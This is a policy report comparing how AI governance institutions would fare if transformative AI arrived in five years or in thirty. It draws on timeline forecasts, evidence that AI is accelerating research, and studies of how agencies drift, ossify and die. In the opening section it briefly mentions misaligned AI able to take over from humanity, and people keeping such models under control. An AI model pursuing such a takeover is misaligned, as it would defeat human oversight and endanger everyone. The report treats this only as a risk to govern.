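# Which present-day AI governance institutions would age well if transformative AI is decades away

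## What would it mean for transformative AI to arrive in thirty years rather than five?

AI governance consists of the laws, public agencies, company policies and international agreements with which people try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Almost all governance of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, dates from 2023 or later, and many of its designers expected decisive changes within a few years.

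Present-day AI governance has five main kinds of institution. Evaluation bodies are public institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff test models for dangerous abilities and for safety. Compute thresholds attach legal duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California's 2025 frontier AI law at 10^26. Safety frameworks are published company policies on which model abilities would call for which precautions. AI laws, of which the AI Act is the most extensive, require developers to document, test and report. International agreements range from summit declarations with no legal force to a Council of Europe treaty on AI.

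This report compares how today's AI governance institutions would fare if transformative AI arrived in five years, around the end of 2031, or in thirty, around the end of 2056. The thirty-year case is a planning scenario, not a forecast. Much of the evidence from 2026 points to an earlier date, but many forecasters still put a substantial share of their probability in the 2050s and beyond.

### A definition by effects

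Transformative AI is AI whose effects change civilisation, following the philosopher Toby Ord's definition in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). His examples are AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress, and AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that its goals ran against its makers' intentions. Ord chooses this threshold because plans that mature after it will probably be disrupted. An AI timeline is an estimate of the time left until AI reaches this threshold, and it is better expressed as a spread of probabilities than as a single year.

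Defining transformative AI by test scores would give a very different date. By late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. It has also solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reports OpenAI's solution, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Ord mentions an article in *Nature* that already counts current models as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most mental work. None of this settles whether civilisation has changed. A mathematical proof is complete once a computer has checked it, but a drug needs trials, a factory has to be built, and a hospital has to reorganise its staff. The overall pace of progress doubles only when enough of these slower activities speed up too.

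Ord's takeover example is hard to apply here because it concerns what AI could do rather than what it has done. A model could become capable of takeover while the economy looked much as it does now. So a thirty-year case has to suppose either that models stay below that level for decades or that people keep more capable ones under control.

### What the forecasts leave for after 2050

Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, with about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years. A smooth curve through those points, log-normal in shape with a longer tail to the right, puts roughly a third of the probability after 2050 and a little under 30% after 2056.

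Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading voice for short timelines, has a narrower spread. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, but with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and about 10% of the probability lies more than 25 years away. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this forecast would conclude that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms from now.

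Surveys of larger groups come out later. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, questioned its standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI strictly. A commercial system must beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if so, a median year of 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, which leaves about 60% for after 2050 or never. (Multiplying medians from different answers is rough arithmetic.)

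The panel also gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI would be at least as historically important as agriculture by 2040. Their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the panel would date transformative AI earlier than AGI.

Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast for when machines would match people at their work was 2047. When the question was about "full automation of labor", the median was more than 69 years later.

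| Forecast | What it dates | Median | Share after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, as reported by Ord | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | about 10% |
| Ord | transformative AI | 2038 | about a third |
| Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, as reported by Ord | full automation of remote work | 2045 | under half |
| AI researchers in 2023, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | machines matching people at their work | 2047 | a little under half |
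| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, strictly defined | 2047, if before 2100 | a little under 60%, including never |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, strictly defined | 2050, if before 2100 | about 60%, including never |

Every forecast in the table predates November 2026, when the short end of the range moved sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI outdoes top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo's probability of a date beyond 2050 is presumably now lower than the 10% Ord reported. All of these figures assume no substantial deliberate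 slowdown.

### The evidence for early arrival

A study of a single company moved them most. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to find out how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On an index that combines many test scores into one number, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious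 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. It runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80% figure, which matters most for forecasts. Even so, METR's central estimate of 1.9 is well above what some close observers had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

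Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument starts from the fact that models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If overall progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must supply all the extra. Had the two contributed equally before, algorithmic progress must now run three times as fast, and Cotra allows a range of two to three. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Suppose both matter equally, so that

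progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute keeps growing as before, doubling progress then takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Cotra guesses that the present figure is about ten, because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If faster research produces better AI researchers, which speed up research again, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

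The weak point is the square-root formula, which lets extra labour make up for missing experiment compute without limit. If researchers, human or artificial, have to wait for chips, the compounding slows. That is a reason to doubt the one-year extrapolation, but it gives little support to a thirty-year one.

Forecasters have also mostly underestimated recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most and AI experts by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows the same tendency. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey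 had closed. The panel's 60% probability for after 2050 should therefore be discounted, but it is less clear by how much, because the panel's errors concern what models can do on tests, while the thirty-year case depends mostly on how fast the world changes in response.

### The case for slow change

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest argument that the world will respond slowly to AI. It classes AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. It argues that there are limits on how fast a new ability can affect the economy, because companies have to build products around it and reorganise their work, and regulators have to approve the results. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan could cite average economic growth, unemployment below 5% and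 rising employment even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. Growth has since picked up. Axios (November 2026), in "U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter", attributed part of that to investment in AI itself, but spending on the technology is weak evidence of what it yields.

Their emphasis has shifted as models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect abilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This gap matters for METR's assessment, which relies on verifiable tasks. But Anthropic's research also includes open-ended work.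 If METR is right that AI causes most of the speed-up there, then either much of AI research can be broken into checkable pieces or people are doing the rest well enough that the gap matters little.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict limits govern its progress. The disagreement is about whether AI can remove the bottlenecks that slow it. A system better than the best experts could design products, reorganize workflows and prepare regulatory filings. But it could not make a patient's body respond to a drug any sooner, and a legislature or hospital board might still want to deliberate at its usual pace. Kapoor and colleagues treat these obstacles as problems to work on. For instance, they ask whether computer simulation could shorten drug testing, a reform that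 would bring transformative AI closer if it succeeded.

A review in Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors assess new scholarship, argues from the slow-change thesis that rules written now for superintelligence will turn out to have targeted the wrong thing, even if superintelligence does become dangerous one day. The review exempts laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and job losses, from this criticism.

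As of December 2026, a probability between a tenth and a third that transformative AI arrives after 2050 looks defensible, with the lower half of that range more plausible since November. That is well below the survey figures but still too high to ignore.

### Four routes to a thirty-year case

If transformative AI takes thirty years to arrive, the world will be different by then, whatever caused the delay. Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years ago, and he thinks the leading companies, the core technology and the governments in power could all be different even by 2035. People may have stopped listening to those who warned of imminent danger. What regulators would need to do would also depend on why transformative AI was delayed.

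*AI as Normal Technology* describes a world in which models keep improving while firms and public services take decades to adopt them. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, and that rivals can match frontier abilities within months. Misuse would therefore arrive in about five years, while the economic transformation would take about thirty. Regulators would face strong, cheap models available to very many people, and would need staff who understand clinics, courts and banks as well as staff who can test models.

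A technical plateau would look different. Progress might stall at the boundary between verifiable and open-ended work, or when developers can no longer afford larger training runs. METR's failure to find a bottleneck makes a plateau within the next year hard to argue for, but it is much weaker evidence about 2030. During a plateau, lagging developers would catch up, so the frontier would no longer be limited to a few companies whose staff regulators know. Testers would have time to learn what the models can and cannot do, and political attention would drift elsewhere. The trouble would come when progress resumed, quite possibly with a kind of system that the existing rules don't describe.

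Investment or chip supply could also collapse. Ord imagines a bursting bubble that bankrupts the overextended first movers, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that cuts the West off from its biggest source of chips. American export controls could meanwhile have spurred China to build a strong chip industry of its own. Regulators would find that the companies that made safety promises had failed or changed hands, along with their models, and that the new leaders, perhaps in another country, had made no promises. Existing models would keep running, because using a model takes far less compute than training one. A crash alone would probably delay transformative AI by only five or ten years, since investors return and factories get rebuilt, so a thirty-year timeline would require other causes too.

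The remaining possibility is that governments and companies deliberately hold development back because they fear the result. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point to a scenario of their own, *AI 2040: Plan A*. If the evidence for rapid automation of research holds up, restraint may be the likeliest way to a date as late as 2056. It also requires the most from institutions, because they cause the delay. A later government can repair the harm a weak agency does under slow adoption, but under restraint a single serious lapse could end the delay. Chips and published research would keep improving, so a secret project would need less money and fewer people each year. Inspectors would have to keep catching such projects for three decades, and the better they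 did this, the less the public would see of the danger that justified their budget.

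## What does it mean for an institution to age well or badly?

An institution ages well if it keeps doing useful work on the problem it was created to address, or if it ends because the problem has ended or someone better placed has taken over the work. It ages badly if the problem remains and the useful work stops. How long an institution lasts is a poor guide to how well it ages. Inspectors who had to keep watch for thirty years could fail in several ways without anyone closing their agency, and a law can stay in force for forty years while its effect turns into something its drafters never intended. An agency that closes after five years may have finished its work.

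Institutions age badly in five main ways: drift, ossification, capture, hollowing out, and abolition while the need remains.

Drift is a change in a rule's effect that happens because the world changes while the rule stays the same. The simplest case is a cash benefit that legislators never raise in line with prices. Jacob Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) argued that most American social programmes had survived attempts to cut them but protected people less and less completely as society changed. In 2005 Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen listed drift among the ways institutions change without being replaced, and Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* argues that such slow changes can matter a great deal. In 2015 Hacker, Thelen and Paul Pierson narrowed the definition to cases where at least some people in politics recognise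 the new effect and the rule still stays as it is. Drift in this sense is political, because people who gain from the new effect only have to block an amendment, which attracts much less notice than passing a law.

Ossification means that a rule or body becomes so hard to change that it stays the same even when everyone can see it is out of date. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the US Environmental Protection Agency, used the word at a conference in 1990, and the law professor Thomas McGarity made it famous. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that extra steps, analyses and reviews had made the ordinary procedure for making federal rules so burdensome that agencies were looking for ways around it. Drift concerns what a rule does, and ossification concerns whether anyone can change it. They often occur together, but a rule can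 drift even if it is easy to amend, and a rule that nobody can amend does no harm as long as circumstances stay the same.

Capture occurs when a regulator comes to put the interests of the industry it regulates ahead of the public's. A captured agency may still be busy and well funded, with up-to-date rules.

An institution is hollowed out when it still exists but lacks the staff, money, independence or openness it needs for its work. An institute for testing AI models would be hollow if it kept its building and its director but companies no longer let its staff see new models. Lost funding is the easiest of these problems to observe. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) compared the four main rule-writing agencies of the US Department of the Interior. The two whose spending fell after the mid-1970s later issued fewer rules, while the two whose spending grew issued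 more. With only four agencies, though, waning interest in Congress could explain both the smaller budgets and the fewer rules.

The most visible failure is abolition while an institution is still needed. It happens on a known date, so supporters can organise against it. But it can be hard to tell from a sensible reorganisation, as with the US Bureau of Mines. After an explosion killed 78 coal miners in 1968, Congress passed a new mine safety law, and the Bureau proposed 44 rules in three years, up from three or four a year. Members of Congress still doubted that it could do the job. In 1973 the government moved its safety work to a new agency, and in 1977 Congress gave mine regulation to the Department of Labor. The Bureau proposed three rules in the 1980s, and Congress abolished it in 1995. Although the Bureau was hollowed out before it was abolished, other agencies continued to regulate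 mine safety, and the loss was mainly in research. It is therefore more sensible to judge how an institution ages by whether its work continues.

### The 180-day rule for stored e-mail

In 1986 the US Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which sets out when police can make an e-mail provider hand over a customer's messages. For a message that has been in storage for 180 days or less, they need a warrant, which a judge grants only on good evidence of a crime. For an older message, they need only a subpoena or a lesser court order, which are much easier to get.

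The six-month limit was a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for whether the owner still wanted the message. In 1986 few people had e-mail, the web did not exist, and server space was scarce, so providers did not keep mail for long. Users collected their messages much as they would collect letters from a post office. Anything still on the server after half a year had probably been abandoned, and the Act in effect treats it that way. Reason (2016) attributes the rule to a failure to foresee that e-mail would become people's main way of communicating.

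Then storage became cheap, and people began to leave all their mail on the provider's server. Hotmail opened a decade after the Act, followed by Yahoo's mail service in 1997 and Gmail in 2004, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2017). A message's age came to show, if anything, that its owner had chosen to keep it. If someone receives the same amount of mail every year and keeps ten years of it, about 95% of those messages are more than 180 days old. The rule once covered a few leftover messages, but it now covers nearly all of a person's correspondence, although no legislator voted for that expansion.

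The Act froze its categories of service as well as its 180-day threshold, which *Litigating Policy Drift* calls categorical freezing and interval freezing. Congress distinguished services that carry messages from services that store or process data for customers, but a modern mail provider does both. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* describes 2015 bills that would have put both kinds of provider under one requirement, dropped the 180-day threshold, and stopped relying on a definition of "electronic storage" that had confused the lower courts.

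Almost everyone agreed that the 180-day rule was defective. By 2013 even the Justice Department, whose investigators benefited from it, supported a warrant requirement, according to Scientific American. In April 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to end the distinction between older and newer emails (Shackford 2016, *House Passes Bill Requiring Search Warrants to Access Your Old Emails*), but by June Shackford judged the bill "probably dead". McCutcheon (2024) counts a decade of failed attempts at reform and argues that the rule is unconstitutional. ZwillGen's guide, updated in April 2026, still describes the rule as part of the statute.

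The practical harm is smaller than one would expect from the Act's wording. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of stored e-mail, and the large providers have generally insisted on one since. But Americans still rely on one regional court and on company policy for a protection that Congress meant to write into law.

### The workplace chemical limits of 1971

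The 180-day rule is in a statute, so only Congress can change it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, can change its own limits on airborne chemicals in workplaces, but it has failed to change most of them.

The 1970 law that created OSHA gave the agency two years to adopt existing standards without hearings or public comment. In 1971 OSHA used this power to issue about 425 exposure limits. Most came from rules for government contractors, which had taken them from a list that a professional association drew up in 1968. The limits were a starting point, and a Senate report on the law called it "essential" that the agency constantly improve and replace them.

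After those two years, every change had to go through a much slower procedure. OSHA must publish a proposal, take comments and hold a hearing if anyone asks for one. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court added that OSHA must first show that workers face a "significant risk" under the current limit. The agency must also show that the affected industries have the technology to meet a new limit and can afford it. By 1988 it had completed 24 standards for particular substances. It warned that at this pace, reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades, and that it would never catch up with new ones.

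In 1989 OSHA tried to update its chemical exposure limits all at once, with a single rule covering 428 substances. The rule lowered the limits for 212, set first-time limits for 164 and left the other 52 unchanged. OSHA estimated that it would prevent an average of 683 deaths a year. Industry groups sued, complaining of haste and thin evidence. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, sued because it thought the limits too weak. Together they contested 23 of the limits, according to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), but in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all 428.

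In *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (Justia), the judges accepted that OSHA could deal with many substances in one rule, but held that each limit needed its own evidence. For most substances, OSHA had summarised a few studies and announced a limit without estimating how many workers would fall ill or explaining why it chose that limit. Its limit for bismuth telluride seemed to rest on one study in which animals showed almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration. OSHA also compared the cost of controlling the solvent perchloroethylene with the profits of a whole sector that included funeral homes, barbers and photography studios, although only the sector's dry cleaners would have paid that cost.

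Each of these criticisms is fair on its own, but their combined effect was a problem. The court left OSHA with substance-by-substance review, which the agency had given up because it was too slow, and workers went back to the 1971 limits.

In 1995 OSHA tried again on a smaller scale. It picked sixty substances, narrowed them to twenty and then to seven, studied those for several years and issued no rule. It dropped some of the seven because exposure had already fallen or employers had controlled it themselves, and others because the analysis would have cost too much. Almost everyone at OSHA's meetings, from both industry and labour, agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported the agency's plan for doing it.

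According to OSHA's website as of June 2026, the agency has set new exposure limits for 16 substances since 1970 and issued 13 carcinogen standards that contain no numerical limit. *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date* (2015), in the trade magazine ISHN, reports that David Michaels, when he ran the agency, put the figure at "about 30", which presumably includes both groups. It also reports that 95% of the limits had not changed since 1971. OSHA calls many of its limits outdated and inadequate. It prints stricter limits from California and two expert bodies beside its own and suggests that employers consider using those. Judged by survival alone, the 1971 table of limits is a success, since it has been in force for 55 years and employers must still obey it.

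OSHA's fast procedure for setting limits expired after two years, but the limits it set that way remained in force. An AI rule would be in the same position if officials wrote it in a hurry now and had no equally quick way to rewrite it.

### How common is ossification?

McGarity blamed the courts most, because judges in the 1970s had begun to take what they called a "hard look" at the reasoning behind each rule. He also blamed White House reviews and the analyses that Congress required. If he was right, agencies after the mid-1970s should have issued fewer rules, abandoned more proposals and taken longer to finish the rest.

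The Yackees tested these predictions on the Department of the Interior, which regulates areas as varied as endangered species and mining, and whose main agencies existed throughout the period. They collected all 2,792 rules that the department proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990, matched them with their final versions, and compared the years up to 1975 with the years after. The number of rules per year rose by more than half, and the department completed 89% of its proposals in the earlier period and 88% in the later one. But it became slower. Up to 1975, about 80% of the proposals that became rules did so within 200 days, compared with about 40% afterwards. The time needed to finish nine in ten roughly doubled, from one year to two.

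Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence for serious or widespread ossification is mixed and fairly weak. Their other studies support this. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, though the effect faded or reversed as a proposal aged. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025) surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and again found that agencies issued many rules, apparently quickly.

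The law professor Richard Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had tested the wrong claim. He argued that ossification affects only controversial rules with high stakes, of which the federal government issues about a hundred a year. He also objected to measuring the time from when an agency publishes its proposal. A study of ninety Environmental Protection Agency rules had found that the work took about four years before publication and about one and a half afterwards. And he thought 1975 was the wrong dividing line, because courts had begun to slow agencies down well before then and the Supreme Court had removed some of the obstacles in 1973 and 1978. Pierce admitted, however, that nobody had studied a large sample of high-stakes rules, so his own claim rested on case studies.

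Some of the Yackees' own figures support him. The Fish and Wildlife Service finalized nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60% of its rules under the Endangered Species Act, which are the ones landowners and developers fight over. The Yackees also acknowledge that they could not detect rules an agency never proposed because it expected to lose. OSHA's limits would barely show up in data like theirs, because an agency that gives up on making rules has no slow ones to measure.

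On the other side, Wagner, West and colleagues, including McGarity, traced 462 revisions to 183 original rules at three agencies in *Dynamic Rulemaking*, or about two and a half revisions per rule. They found that agencies have many reasons to update their rules without orders from Congress or the White House. The evidence on both sides is consistent if agencies keep routine rules fairly current but get stuck when a change would be expensive for someone who can sue. Agencies would likely get stuck in this way when revising a numerical threshold that decides which AI companies have legal duties.

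### Five tests

The e-mail and chemical cases, and the quarrel over ossification, suggest five questions to ask of any AI governance institution.

1. What triggers it? A duty may begin at a number, with a named category, after an event or on an official's judgement, and the choice matters more as the wait grows, because numbers and categories have longer to come apart from the danger they stand for.
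2. Who can update it? Update power, the legal authority to change a rule's numbers or definitions without passing a new law, matters more over thirty years, when someone will probably have to rewrite any technical rule several times, than over five, when the first version might last.
3. How independent is it, both of the industry and of the government of the day? This matters more with time, since the United States will hold one presidential election before the end of 2031 and eight before the end of 2056.
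4. How secure are its legal basis and its budget? These matter more over a long wait, because the people who vote the money in 2045 may not remember why anyone wanted the institution.
5. How soon does it pay off? Speed matters less as the wait grows, since a scheme that needs ten years to start working is useless in the five-year case and may be among the best investments in the thirty-year one.

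An institution cannot easily do well on all of these at once. The 180-day rule has nearly as secure a legal basis as American law can give, so a unanimous vote in one chamber was not enough to correct it. If officials can revise a rule in a few weeks, they can fix its mistakes quickly, but a government that dislikes the rule can gut it just as quickly.

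## How long do government agencies and international bodies last?

Many US federal agencies have ended, although political scientists long assumed that government agencies almost never do. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman compared the federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973 and found that 27 had ended, about 15% of the 1923 group. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed 426 agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 (59%) had ended by the close of 1997. Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, but Lewis's article prints 62%.

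Kaufman's agencies died at about 0.3% a year. Lewis counted 251 deaths over 6,550 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency existing for one year), or 3.8% a year, about twelve times Kaufman's rate.

### Why the two counts differ

Kaufman's method left out many of the agencies that died young. An agency had to exist in 1923 or in 1973 to enter the sample, so one that opened in 1933 and closed in 1946 appears on neither list. The full sample of 421 agencies overstates survival further because it includes every agency that opened after 1923 and still existed in 1973, none of which could have counted as a death. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may be less likely to close than independent ones.

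The 1923 agencies that Kaufman studied were also of all ages, whereas Lewis followed each agency from its first year. If agencies are most vulnerable when young, Kaufman's rate applies to established agencies and Lewis's to new ones, which include almost every government body for AI.

The number of deaths also depends on what counts as one. Lewis took the deaths from an appendix to the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal agencies. He did not count an agency as dead if it only changed its name or moved intact into a larger one. He did count it if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and part of its work carried on. The Council on Economic Policy, created in 1973, was absorbed into an Economic Policy Board a year later. The government closed four narcotics agencies when it set up the Drug Enforcement Administration, so his count includes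 four deaths for what was really an expansion of drug policing.

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, acknowledges that the government almost always passes a dead agency's functions to another body. The figures therefore measure how long an organisation keeps its original form, and its work usually lasts longer. If an institution ages well when its work continues, many of the 251 deaths may have done little harm.

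### The most dangerous years

In 1967 the economist Anthony Downs argued that bureaus become less likely to die as they age, because they collect allies over time. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested this on 398 non-temporary post-1946 agencies, 227 of which had ended by 1997.

They expected a different pattern, and their reasoning applies well to technical regulators. Politicians learn how good an agency is mainly from rare bad events, such as scandals or visible failures. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, politicians wait until the failures have piled up. The risk of closure should therefore start low, rise as the evidence comes in, and fall once the worst agencies have gone.

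The data roughly fit that shape, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. The article's abstract puts it at five years and its conclusion at twelve, while its most flexible model cannot distinguish year two from year five. The later decline is better supported than the safe first year, because the difference between years one and five is barely significant at the 10% level.

An AI body founded in 2023 would pass through all the candidate peak years by 2035. Much of the danger to it would therefore fall within the five-year case, and it would have to survive those years to be useful in the thirty-year case.

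Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large. Closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay and moving its programmes elsewhere, so tight budgets may protect agencies from abolition, though they don't protect them from cuts. The deficit's effect weakened when the analysis controlled for the number of new agencies created each year.

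### What predicts survival

Lewis found that agencies created by an act of Congress were about half as likely to end in any given year as those created by executive action. The obvious reason is that a president or department head can often undo an executive decision alone, whereas ending an agency that Congress created normally takes another act of Congress. Such an agency also has supporters on the congressional committees that authorised it. Kaufman had earlier found no difference between the two types.

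Insulation from the president helps too. Lewis's 2004 article looked at several ways in which Congress provides it, and estimated the chance that an agency would survive for fifty years:

- About 60% for agencies exempt from normal review by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, against 20% for others.
- About 35% for agencies whose heads serve fixed terms, against 25% for others.
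- More than twice the usual chance for agencies whose appointees must come from more than one party.

Only 39 agencies in the sample were exempt from budget review and only 23 had party-balancing rules, often the same ones, so the effects are hard to separate. The fixed-term result is statistically the weakest. Regulators had about a 48% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 25% for other agencies. Agencies run by a board or commission were less likely to survive than those with a single head, unless they also had fixed terms and party balance.

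Lewis's explanation is that insulated agencies stay close to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has little reason to close them. Agencies with fixed terms and party balance lasted longer even though these features do not make an agency legally harder to close, which favours Lewis's explanation over the simpler one that insulation protects agencies legally. But Lewis assumed that insulated agencies' policies were closer to Congress's preferences and did not measure this. Congress may also insulate the agencies it already values most, although the effect remained after controlling for an agency's function and for divided government at its creation.

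Changes of party are among the largest risks. Having a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created raised the annual risk by about 67%. The risk was roughly twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and it more than tripled when unified control passed from one party to the other. War multiplied it by about two and a half, because presidents reshuffle agencies to mobilise.

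Good performance may do little to help an agency survive. Between 1989 and 2012, British ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, particularly those that attracted media attention. Missing performance targets did not raise the risk of closure, and the replacements did no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies with financial autonomy were somewhat less likely to be closed.

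### International organisations

International bodies last longer than American agencies, although more of them cease to exist than scholars had assumed. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, whose work includes *What Kills International Organizations?*, traced 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half lasted no more than twenty.

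Here, too, organisations often ended through reorganisation. Successors replaced 61 of the defunct organisations, and another 40 merged with or were absorbed by other bodies. States formally dissolved 58, and 48 lapsed, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni defined as more than ten years without activity.

Outside shocks are a leading reason that international organisations end. A quarter or more of existing organisations ended in each of the 1930s and 1940s. The rate was 5% in the 1980s and rose to 18% in the 1990s, as the Cold War order broke up. Organisations with many members and a global reach were safer than regional ones, perhaps because a crisis in one region leaves other members who still want their services. Technical and scientific bodies ended less often than economic ones. If replacement by a successor counts as survival, security organisations had the lowest survival rate, since states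 tended to drop them altogether when alliances changed. The risk of ending fell as organisations aged, as it did for American agencies after their early years.

*The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 deaths among major bodies since 1815, so size and importance help a body last. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* links a higher risk of death to a larger share of members leaving, but associates the exit of a region's dominant power with survival. Many of these powers later return, often after reforms.

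### A thirty-year estimate for a new agency

The simplest estimate applies Lewis's average death rate for thirty years:

(1 − 0.038)^30 ≈ 0.31.

About three agencies in ten would survive. This treats every year as equally dangerous, which Carpenter and Lewis showed to be wrong. Lewis's 2004 model allows the risk to change with age and gives the chance of surviving to age t as

S(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − u) / 1.39).

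Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and u is a score that rises with each protective feature. The score is 2.26 for an agency created by executive action with no special features, and 2.75 for the same agency with a statute. Since the natural logarithm of 30 is 3.40, the value for the statutory agency is (3.40 − 2.75) / 1.39 = 0.47, and 32% of the bell curve lies above it. The value for the executive agency is 0.82, and 21% of the curve lies above it.

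| Basis of the estimate | Alive after 5 years | Alive after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman's rate, mostly established agencies | 98% | 91% |
| Lewis's average rate, 1946–97 | 82% | 31% |
| Lewis's model, executive action | 68% | 21% |
| Lewis's model, statute | 79% | 32% |
| Lewis's model, statute and regulatory role | 93% | 58% |
| International organisations founded 1815–2005 | about 96% | about 70% |

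The last row assumes that deaths were spread evenly within the first decade and that the average death rate over the first twenty years continued for another ten. It slightly overstates survival because the youngest organisations had existed for only ten years when the count ended.

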